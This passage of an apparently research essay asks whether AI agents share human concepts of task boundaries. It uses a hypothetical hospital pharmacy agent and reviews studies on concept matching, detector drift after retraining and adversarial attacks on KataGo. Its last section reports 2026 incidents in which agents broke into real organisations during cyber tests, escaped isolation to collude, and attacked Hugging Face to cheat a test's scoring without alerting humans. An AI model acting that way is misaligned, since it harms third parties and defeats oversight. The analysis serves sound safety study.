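E and colleagues also tried to improve the match. For each set of three objects, they removed the 66 human-derived dimensions one at a time and noted which removal changed the predicted choice most. They treated that dimension as the reason for the choice and had a language model turn it into a short explanation. They then trained the Qwen models on about 80,000 examples of choices with explanations, mixed with general image tasks so that the models would keep their other abilities.

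For the smallest model, this raised the score from 53.4% to 56.8%. That is a rise from about 57 to 66 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is the noise ceiling. Telling the untrained model which dimension mattered lowered its score to 49.0%. After training, the largest model's score on one general test fell from 87.4% to 83.9%, although its score on another rose by about four points.

Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) had already trained vision models towards human concepts in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They used distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of an already trained network. E and colleagues write that this gave the models human-like hierarchies of concepts. An earlier study by Muttenthaler's group found that how well a network matched human responses depended heavily on its training data and objective,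 and essentially not at all on its size or architecture.

This weakens the hope that more capable models will arrive at human concepts by themselves, at least for judgments of similarity. Models partly match human judgments without special effort, and training on those judgments improves the match. But the held-out choices were new combinations of objects from the same collection of 1,854, so a higher score does not show that the match extends to unfamiliar kinds of objects.

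The hospital could collect its own judgments by asking pharmacists which of several consignments belong to the agent's task. The agent would probably learn quickly how to classify consignments on the shelves. For those in vans or on trolleys, it would learn the majority opinion of the pharmacists who answered, even though the hospital's managers may not have decided whether they belong to the task.

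### Correct answers from unintended rules

Two solvers can also give the same answers for different reasons. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models to state the rule behind each answer, and compared these rules with ones that people had stated in an earlier study. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

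People saw the grids as pictures and solved 73% of the puzzles on their first attempt. The models received the grids either as pictures or as tables of digits, with a code number for each colour. With digits and a medium amount of reasoning, OpenAI's o3 solved 77%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 66% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 60%.

The researchers then classified each stated rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong. When the models could also run Python code, about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

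In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the code number of their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted every example, but the designers had assigned the code numbers arbitrarily, and the rule produced the wrong grid in the test.

The same could happen in the pharmacy if all its items in the training records had stock numbers below 5,000. An agent that sorted by number would classify every record correctly, then treat the pharmacy's next new antibiotic, number 5,001, as not belonging to the pharmacy.

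The gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks, because about 19% of the rules that accompanied people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules had been unintended, the human share of unintended rules would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. This is unlikely, and the wording of the rules supports the researchers' reading, since people more often wrote about objects and shapes while models more often wrote about cells, rows and values. People also never saw the digits, so they could not use them as a shortcut.

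A model might also use a different rule from the one it states, but its grid followed from its stated rule in more than 90% of the cases that the researchers checked. However, when each model solved 48 puzzles three times, its rules received the same classification all three times in only about 55% of cases. A pharmacy agent that states its boundary correctly in one test might work from a different rule the next day.

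When the puzzles were shown as pictures, the models failed in the opposite way. Even with Python code, o3 produced the right grid for only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. It often grasped the concept but could not apply it, much as an agent might describe the pharmacy's limits correctly and then misread which shelf a box was on.

### What holds for newer models

Beger and colleagues did not test models released after those three. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *ConceptARC at Scale*, but without human solvers or stated rules. They wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 concepts. Each puzzle had three examples and ten test grids, while the original puzzles had up to four examples and three test grids. Because the puzzles were new, models could not have seen them during training.

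They tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and gave them the grids as digits. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids, and Gemma-4-31B solved 58.0%. The models did better on spatial concepts than on comparison and counting. Qwen3.5-27B scored 83% on "center" and 58% on "inside and outside", but only 36% on "same and different" and 33% on "count".

Qwen3.5-27B's answers were also inconsistent within a puzzle. It solved at least one of the ten test grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. Faulty puzzles do not seem to explain this, because at least one model solved all ten grids in 69% of the puzzles. Concluding from one correct answer that the model had the rule would often have been wrong.

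The best-supported finding at present is that models answer inconsistently, but the evidence covers only open-weight models, and the strongest closed models may do better. Nobody has shown whether newer models use unintended rules as often as o3 did. One would expect such rules to produce inconsistent answers, but applying the right rule carelessly would produce them too. The models' difficulty with pictures also needs retesting, and the 2025 scores should not be used to describe current systems.

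More examples may help. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network, VARC, from scratch on the new puzzles. It solved 18% of the test grids with three examples per puzzle and 77% with 24, more than any pretrained model solved with three. The hospital could collect 24 labelled cases of each distinction instead of three with little extra effort.

They also examined how Qwen3.5-27B represented the puzzles internally. They took pairs of puzzles that shared a label and checked how often the two were closer to each other than to a puzzle with a different label, which would happen half the time by chance. In the layer with the clearest pattern, this happened 73% of the time for puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 64.5% of the time for puzzles with the same concept. The model therefore grouped puzzles more by operation than by the designers' concepts.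 A pharmacy agent that did likewise might treat taking a box from a shelf and taking one from a ward trolley as nearly the same act, although only one is within its task boundary.

### Cases outside the sample

These experiments can show that people and a model agree about the cases the researchers sampled. If a pharmacist and the agent agree about all of 100 randomly chosen consignments, the hospital can be 95% confident that they would disagree about no more than roughly 3% of consignments of the same kind. With 300 consignments, the limit falls to 1%. But the calculation doesn't cover kinds of consignment missing from the records, such as the first delivery by drone.

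Agreement on a sample also doesn't show that a person and a machine will apply a word to the same things outside it. Suppose the pharmacist tells the agent to throw out old stock, meaning stock past its expiry date, while the agent has learned to look for stock that nobody has used for a long time. They will agree about most boxes, but the agent will throw out an unexpired antidote that the hospital keeps for rare poisonings.

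Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025), in *Alignment Games*, analyse mismatches like this one. In their example, one person takes a request to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old to mean bright cartoons, and another takes it to mean bold shapes and less text. Two collaborators can consider different features, want different values for the same feature, or weigh the features differently. They propose that the system show which features it is using, so that the person can correct the interpretation as well as the result. An agent that announced "old means unused for a year" would give the pharmacist a chance to save the antidote. They developed their framework from earlier research and worked examples, so its practical benefit still needs testing.

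The experiments also cover only some of what a concept has to do. Shani (2026), in *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, lists thirteen functions, including judging similarity, sorting things into categories, telling close concepts apart, extending a concept to new cases and revising it given new evidence. A system can sort things broadly without telling close cases apart. Odd-one-out tests measure similarity, the category study measures sorting, and ConceptARC measures whether a solver can extend a rule to a new grid. None of them measures revision, but a task boundary has to hold even after a person and a model each learn something new and may no longer agree.

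Shani also applied nine mathematical theories of concepts to the same set of human category judgments, and the results differed. A single score for how well a model matches people therefore depends partly on the theory behind the measurement. Random samples are also a weak test, because an experimenter, or an agent with something to gain, can search for cases where the model and people disagree.

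### Concepts that people lack

A capable model may also have concepts that no person has. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched its internal numbers for patterns that corresponded to strategic concepts. They kept the concepts that another network could learn from example positions and that were largely absent from human games.

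They then tried to teach the concepts to four leading grandmasters. Each player worked through positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's choices in them, and then worked through new positions. All four did better on the new positions. The sample is small, and practice may explain part of the improvement, but the result suggests that experts can learn at least some of a machine's concepts from examples.

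This result mildly supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the players could apparently learn concepts that centuries of human chess had missed. It is less reassuring for defining a task boundary, because the researchers had selected concepts that were easy enough to teach, and their students were among the best players in the world. The test also measured whether the players found AlphaZero's moves, which they could have done with a similar concept that gives different answers in other positions.

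Suppose the pharmacy agent finds a measure of suppliers' behaviour that predicts shortages but that pharmacists have no word for. If its rule were to avoid raising that measure outside the hospital, the staff could not tell whether it was obeying or settle borderline cases. The agent can use such a measure to make predictions, but the boundary should be defined by consequences the staff can recognise, such as an empty shelf in another hospital. The agent would then have to translate its predictions into those terms, and the staff would again depend on it to do so honestly.

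### Permission and side effects

Most of this evidence concerns birds, tools and coloured grids, which are very different from a rule about what an agent may do. The most relevant tests give agents office tasks and record whether they do anything the user did not authorise. These tests measure behaviour, so they cannot fully distinguish an agent that misunderstands its permissions from one that understands and ignores them. But they show how much people agree about the boundary.

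*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions, but it also archives some messages and deletes others. She loses nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions. Across the benchmark's 286 tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. On controlled pairs of tasks, they did so at similar rates whether the unauthorised action was directly harmful (17.9%) or not (20.8%). Permission is a different concept from harm, so teaching an agent to avoid harm would not teach it what it is permitted to do.

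People and models differ most clearly when a request is ambiguous. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of the changes the user has authorised. Some requests are ambiguous, such as one to forward a colleague's email when two messages have the same subject. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but they changed something without asking in 38.8% of the runs on ambiguous tasks.

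Three people who had not helped write the benchmark judged a sample of its boundaries. When a clear majority agreed about a change, their verdict matched the benchmark's in 72 of 78 cases (92%). They reached no majority on some other changes. They also agreed that the agent should have asked for clarification in 10 of the 13 ambiguous tasks they reviewed. People therefore share much, but not all, of the concept of permission, and a model trained to match one written boundary would learn its writers' judgments in the contested cases.

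Even one person may have two boundaries in mind. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a user study that scores each action on whether the task required it and, separately, on whether the person would have wanted the agent to ask first. Booking an airport ride that someone requested is part of the task, but they may still want to approve the booking.

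Reordering morphine is part of the pharmacy agent's job, but the chief pharmacist may still want to see every order first. Taking medicine from a ward trolley is outside its job. If the hospital records objections to both as "refused", an agent that learns from the records cannot tell "ask me first" from "this is not your job". It might stop ordering morphine altogether, or conclude that it may take medicine from a trolley if it asks first. The hospital should log the two kinds of refusal separately.

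## Experiments that retrain a model or search for exceptions to its concepts

A pharmacist and an agent may agree about every consignment in a sample, but the agent may later learn something new or have a reason to look for consignments on which they differ. Researchers have studied both situations, though seldom with task boundaries. Some locate a concept inside a network, train the network further and check whether the concept is still in the same place. Others train an opponent to look for situations that a strong program misjudges, most thoroughly in the board game Go.

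### Carrying a detector into a retrained model

The usual detector is a linear probe. It gives each input a score of w·x + b, where x is the numbers in one layer of the network, w is a set of fixed weights and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of the layer's possible states, and inputs whose states lie further along it score higher as examples of the concept.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in four base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Many of the harmful and harmless requests shared alarming words, such as "kill" in killing a person and killing a computer process. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's instruction-following version of its base model and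 to a version trained by distillation, on about 800,000 samples prepared with a stronger model.

The probes were evaluated by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their AUC was between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models, and moving to a successor changed it by between −0.011 and +0.027. But the direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one rotated by 17° to 35°. Directions unrelated to harm rotated by similar amounts under distillation.

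The probe could tolerate this because its score responds only to movement along its own weights. If the two classes were equally round clouds and the direction rotated by an angle θ, the old probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. That predicts 82% to 86% for the distilled models, but the probes kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the rotation was at right angles to their weights.

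Distillation degraded the probes' cut-off more than their ranking of requests. On a separate set of requests that sounded harmful but were benign, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. A task boundary needs a cut-off, so these false positives matter more for the pharmacy than a stable AUC does. After retraining, a detector for "belongs to the pharmacy" might still rank shelves above vans and vans above trolleys, but count many more trolleys as part of the pharmacy.

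Part of what carried over to the separate set was also wording that sounds harmful. A classifier that saw only the text of the requests reached an AUC of 0.640 on that set, and the probes in the base models reached between 0.669 and 0.840.

Results are similar for sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's state with a dictionary of features. Tsatsos recounts a test in which a base model's dictionary preserved 98.85% of the chat version's ability to predict text, compared with 99.01% for the chat version's own dictionary. The same method worked poorly on another model. In a later test on three families of models, the old features stayed relevant but became active in different patterns, so a feature can keep its label after what it represents has changed. Directions that revealed deliberately planted misbehaviour carried over between models with the same base, but not to models with a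 different one. If the hospital bought its next agent from another company, it would probably have to rebuild its detectors.

### When further training moves the concept further

Some training moves a direction much more. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) follows one direction through the training stages of two Olmo models. Between the base model and the later stages, the direction turned by about 44° in the smaller model (cosine 0.72) and 34° in the larger (cosine 0.83). The later stages differed from one another by less than 4° (cosine at least 0.998), so nearly all the movement came in the first stage after the base model.

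Studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its results, preserves concept directions. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a direction that separated reasoning from memorisation rotated by roughly 63° (an average cosine of about 0.45 with the original). The paper calls such a direction "an empirical anchor, not a guaranteed invariant". But *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved concept directions, while training on example answers compressed some of them. Tsatsos excluded models that had undergone only reinforcement learning because their internal states had barely changed.

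One possible explanation is that the amount of movement depends on how much the model has to learn. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that when a task was new to a model, reinforcement learning changed the model's language more than training on examples did. Copies of the same model trained on the same task with different random seeds also became harder for one another to read. These results concern the text models write, so they are only indirect evidence about internal concepts. They suggest, though, that a boundary will be hardest to maintain when the agent is learning something new, and that engineers could not predict the change by watching another copy.

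*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports the largest failure. After 1,500 further steps of ordinary training, probes that had matched a model performed near chance in all six pairs tested.

### A detector that fails and a concept that disappears

When a probe stops working after training, either the model no longer contains the concept or it now represents the concept in a way the probe cannot detect. In Dingeto's six pairs, the concept was still there but represented differently. Dingeto ran the same inputs through the model before and after training and fitted an affine map (multiplication by a fixed matrix plus a constant) between the two sets of internal numbers. With this map, the old probes worked as well as before in all nine cases tested, without relabeling any data. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance.

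In another experiment, by Dingeto, training removed the concept itself. The small models in this experiment read stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so the correct details were known exactly. Training pushed each internal state towards a version of itself that another network had reconstructed from a written explanation. The models still predicted text as well as before, but existing probes could no longer read details they had read before the training, and newly trained probes failed too. As with the pharmacy agent's merged category "in the building", no translation can recover the lost distinction.

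Engineers can tell these situations apart by testing the old detector and a newly trained one on the same retrained model:

| Old detector | New detector | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The concept is still in the same place | Check the cut-off |
| Fails | Works | The concept has moved | Translate or retrain the detector |
| Fails | Fails | The distinction is gone, or stored in a form the detector can't read | Stop the agent and restore the distinction by training |

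The last row is ambiguous because a linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. A success in the second row can also be misleading because people supply the labels for the new detector, so it can find a pattern that fits the labelled shelves and suppliers but treats vans differently from the old detector. A translation needs no new labels, but the hospital must keep a working copy of the agent's previous version.

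After a model is retrained, a probe's score can change because the model changed or because the old probe fits it less well, and the old probe alone can't separate the two. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a model to play each of 30 personas, fitted a new probe to each version, and applied the old and new probes to both the original model and the retrained ones. Retraining lowered the average score by 0.35 on the old probe and by 0.29 on the new ones, so most of the change was in the model and only 0.06 came from the old probe fitting less well.

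A falling score is easiest to misread when people want it to fall. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. If the hospital trained its agent to lower a detector's score for "taking ward stock", the score might reach zero either because the agent had stopped taking stock or because the detector no longer recognised the behaviour.

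Similarity scores between networks cannot settle this either. One such score, CKA, stays the same when a representation is rotated, yet rotation can be enough to make a fixed detector fail. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compared ways of training a model over seven successive rounds and found that the method with the lowest CKA on mathematical text (0.13) was not the one that moved the model's internal numbers most. That result comes from a single training run.

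Dingeto also tried to prevent the loss by penalizing the model during training whenever small linear predictors failed to read chosen details from its internal state. In the template models, new probes could read the chosen details perfectly, with almost no drop in text prediction quality. In a language model with 160 million parameters, new probes reached an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00 for 8 or 64 chosen words, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the method. With 512 words, a simple version of the predictors scored well by always outputting "absent", and a new probe could not read any of the words.

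The hospital could use this method to keep shelves and trolleys separate in the agent's model even when the distinction didn't improve forecasts. It would have to name the distinction before the agent lost it, then check the result with an independent probe.

### How a Go program misjudged circular groups

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are called its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the group comes off the board. Judging whether a group can survive is a basic skill in the game.

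KataGo is an open-source Go program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Its search effort is measured in visits per move, and with a few thousand it is much stronger than any human player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This program could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the evaluation, but had no access to the network's weights.

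The opponent first learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too early, which worked only when KataGo did little or no search. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a new opponent, which lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won 97% of 1,000 games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It lost to human amateurs, so it had found a weakness in KataGo without learning to play Go well.

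KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until about one move before it lost the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the strategy from the game records. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he won even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, offered an explanation in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points, so the network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. For example, if the total arriving from the east is three and the stone has one liberty of its own, the total passed west is four. This works for a line or a branching shape, but in a ring the total can keep circulating and include the same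 liberties repeatedly, so the network overestimates the group's safety.

Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. When he edited a position to break the ring, KataGo's error disappeared, even when the inner group was still surrounded. He estimated that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

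The pharmacy agent could develop a similar flaw if it estimated its stock by adding up recorded transfers. A crate that went from the pharmacy to a ward and back might count twice. Such loops might be too rare in the records for anyone to notice the double counting, but an agent short of its target of 80 consignments could reach it by sending crates out and back.

The post presents the case as a point against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Go has few basic concepts, yet a program that had played an enormous number of games had learned something that matched one of them in almost every case but wasn't the same concept. Wu found that three separately trained programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, also badly misjudged the same kind of position. A hospital that compared programs with a shared error like this would find that they agreed, and might take that as evidence that they were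 right.

### The attempted repairs

How much the case counts against the hypothesis depends on whether KataGo had one faulty concept that a little training could correct or many separate errors. In December 2022, Wu's project began using positions that contained rings as the starting points for a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%. The original opponent soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used only 32 visits. After the researchers trained the opponent further against such networks, it won again.

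Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two other repairs. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new program around a vision transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly. The table shows how often opponents that used rings won after further training:

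| Version attacked | Repair | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 network | Some training games start with rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 network | More training of the same kind | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 network | Positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Separately trained KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

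The repairs had some effect. According to FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board*, the opponent that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81% when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. Attackers generally needed more computing power than before, though usually still a fraction of what the defender had used.

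The transformer result weakens Wu's explanation, because a transformer doesn't have to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect the training method, because a program that plays only against itself rarely encounters a ring, whatever its architecture. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu added that ring positions vary in so many ways (the size of the ring, the liberties of each group, whether the inner group is alive) that the network did not generalize from some of them to the rest. People find the variants about equally easy.

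KataGo also still made other errors after training against rings. One opponent won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones for no reason. The trick depends on a rule against repeating earlier positions. The rule almost never affects the result of a game, and Wu found that KataGo's predictions for these positions were the same whichever version of it applied.

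These figures are out of date because KataGo's networks have changed since May 2024. KaTrain, a program for studying Go with KataGo, now comes with a transformer network. The 2024 test gives little reason to expect that using a transformer would by itself remove the weakness, but it doesn't show how a current network would do against a newly trained opponent.

### Average agreement and agreement under search

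KataGo could be superhuman and still lose to a weak player because its strength and its weakness were measured on different sets of positions. If p(x) is the probability that case x arises and e(x) is the chance of an error in that case, the average error is the sum of p(x)e(x) over all cases. An opponent who can choose the case will pick the one with the largest e(x) it can find, however small p(x) is.

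Carol's coin, from the theorem on natural latents, shows how far the average can be from the worst case. Averaged over all possible biases, her two batches of 1,000 flips disagree about which side is more frequent only about 1.8% of the time. Nearly all of that disagreement comes from biases close to one half, which together have 6% of the probability. But someone who picks the coin can choose a bias of exactly one half, and the batches then disagree about half the time.

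With 100,000 flips in each batch, the average disagreement falls to about 0.2%, but someone who picks a fair coin still gets disagreement half the time. Playing Go better did not protect KataGo for the same reason. It already judged common positions well, and improving further on those did not help it judge rings.

The comparison is imperfect, because a coin with a bias near one half is a fringe case and a ring is not. Any competent player can see that the ring is in danger. So marking the vans and trolleys as doubtful isn't enough to protect the hospital. The agent may also make mistakes on cases that seem clear to every pharmacist but that it has rarely met. Random tests can easily miss these cases. If they make up one consignment in a thousand, 1,000 random checks have more than a one-in-three chance of missing all of them.

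A planner can find these errors even if it isn't trying to break the rule. Suppose the pharmacy agent considers 1,000 plans that would take medicine from the wards, and its concept of the boundary wrongly approves 1% of them. If those ten forbidden plans fill the shelves faster than any permitted plan, the agent will choose one of them every time, even though its concept classifies 99% of the forbidden plans correctly.

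### How closely this resembles an agent changing its own model

In the retraining experiments, engineers chose the new data and the model kept its architecture. Most of the changes they measured look like the problem of unknown representation. The loss of details in Dingeto's study comes closest to a merging of two categories. None of these studies shows a model replacing its categories because it had discovered better ones. Tsatsos measured only whether a probe could read the concept, not whether the concept still governed the model's behaviour.

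The Go experiments involve a much harder search, but the defender stayed fixed while its opponent trained, so it did not redraw its concepts. A separate program, rewarded only for winning, did the searching. The pharmacy agent's planner would work inside the same system as the concept, so it could consult the concept any number of times, but it would find only the errors that helped with its task.

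Researchers could test a task boundary directly by combining both methods in a simulated hospital, where the simulator records the true place and owner of every consignment. They would first fix the rule, for example that shelves and vans are inside and trolleys are outside. They would then train several copies of an agent, each with a different definition of the boundary, based on scanner readings, a direction in the agent's current model, or a shared concept that engineers locate again after every change.

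Next they would retrain all the copies on a task that rewards sorting medicine by the week it is needed instead of by location, and confirm that the agents' categories had changed. They would use the old, translated and new detectors to test whether each model still represented the difference between shelves and trolleys, and count how often each copy took ward medicine on ordinary days. Finally, they would train a second program to arrange shortages, deliveries and emergencies that led the agent to take ward medicine without detecting that it had crossed the boundary. They could give this program 14% as much compute as was used to train the agent, the same proportion as in the first successful ring attack, and would retrain it after every repair.

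The shared concept would pass if, under this search, the agent broke the boundary no more often after retraining than before, and less often than the other copies did. If the agent behaved well on ordinary days but often broke the boundary under search, its concept would be like KataGo's. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with the rule reversed, so that trolleys are inside and vans outside. If only one version of the rule survived retraining, it would have lasted because it happened to match the agent's own categories, and the hospital could not rely on this kind of boundary for a rule that didn't match them.

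## Incidents and tests in which AI agents left their assigned task

Several times during 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems that were not part of their assigned tasks. In each case, the agent may have misjudged where its task ended, or it may have recognised the boundary and crossed it.

A pharmacy agent that takes medicine from a ward trolley may believe that trolleys are part of the pharmacy, which is a failure of shared concepts. It may instead know that trolleys belong to the wards, but mistake this one for the pharmacy's because it is mislabeled. Or it may know whose trolley it is and take the medicine anyway. A better concept of the pharmacy would fix only the first problem.

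### A boundary that depended on a false statement

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which the company's Claude models broke into three real organisations. Anthropic found these runs in July by reviewing 141,006 runs. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its instructions stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access and set no limit on where it could look. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

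The task boundary therefore depended on the factual claim that everything the model could reach was part of the exercise. It is as if the hospital had told its agent that every cupboard its key opens belongs to the pharmacy, and a locksmith had then fitted the same lock to cupboards on the wards.

In four of the runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional company, found the real one and broke into it. The task's boundary depended on a name that referred to two organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI models similarly broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional target.

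In all four runs, though, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, and it continued. Anthropic says that models that did this assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but its account reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs. The other two could be cases of disregard.

Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in the run, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. Its concept of what was out of bounds matched Anthropic's, but it was wrong about being in a simulation.

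It is harder to tell whether that error was honest. An agent that is merely bad at telling simulations from reality should also sometimes mistake a fictional company for a real one and stop. If it makes only mistakes that let it continue, the goal of finishing the task is probably influencing its beliefs. A single run is not enough to distinguish these possibilities. Anthropic thinks the lengths to which Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed.

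An internal research model also broke into a real company's application, but later stopped after finding that the computer had no connection with the exercise and concluding that it was real. It was the only one of the three models to change its conduct when it recognised the boundary. Anthropic notes that it was also the newest, but cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic classifies the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. That is a reasonable reading of most of the evidence, but Anthropic built the models and wrote the instructions. The low rate of breaches, six in 141,006 runs or about one in 23,500, is not very reassuring either, because it depends on how many runs gave a model a path to a real system as well as on what models do when they find one.

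### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, mostly knew they were outside their task. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test in which each had to break into a particular program through one specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to complete that way.

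Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of these agents discovered a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

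Most of the attackers wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could pass impossible tasks by cheating. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scoring system. The investigators checked a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood what they were doing. Agents often wrote that the attack was not intended, and the investigators found none that took it to be part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway.

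These agents' concept of their task boundary seems to have been good enough. Natural abstractions would not have helped, because the agents had already placed Hugging Face on the correct side of the boundary. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting the company's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

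The agents could also draw fine distinctions. One had found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and wondered whether this would be improper. It asked the other agents for consent instead of asking a person, and it did not send the email after one of them vetoed the idea as social engineering. Only three to six agents considered alerting humans to the misconduct, and none did. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead.

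This suggests that the agents may have misjudged who could authorise them, even though they knew what their task was. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some cases, and they may have taken their peers' requests as instructions. A pharmacy agent could know which trolleys belong to the wards and still accept another agent's permission to empty one, though that agent had no authority to give it.

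The evidence has several weaknesses. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the dates, agreed on the questions with them, and could redact non-public information, though they reported that no important redactions went undisclosed. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. They did not have time to check in detail how it had classified the 100 agents' motives. At least 96 transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, although every case the investigators found was an obvious small test. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not rerun a situation with different instructions to see whether its behavior changed.

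### Limits that nobody had written down

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July. It ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios, these came from a few connected behaviours, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

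This time the internet connection was deliberate. According to OpenAI, the institute wanted the agents to be able to download tools, and the instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits. The instructions did not specify how the agents could use the open internet. Software developers unconnected to the challenge were on neither list, though anyone who understood the challenge's purpose would have considered them outside its scope.

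An agent that attacks such people may have failed to apply the boundary to a case that the instructions did not mention, or it may have understood the purpose and exploited the gap. IT Brief UK reports that UK AISI attributes the behaviour to persistent pursuit of the assigned objective, which fits either reading.

### Tests in simulation

In September, the institute published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), a test that recreated this kind of situation without involving real people. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by tampering with software they rely on. Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the computer systems and people that GPT-6 Astra dealt with. Most runs began with a summary of earlier work, which agents use when the full record of a task is too long for them to process. The institute switched off OpenAI's cyber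 classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity.

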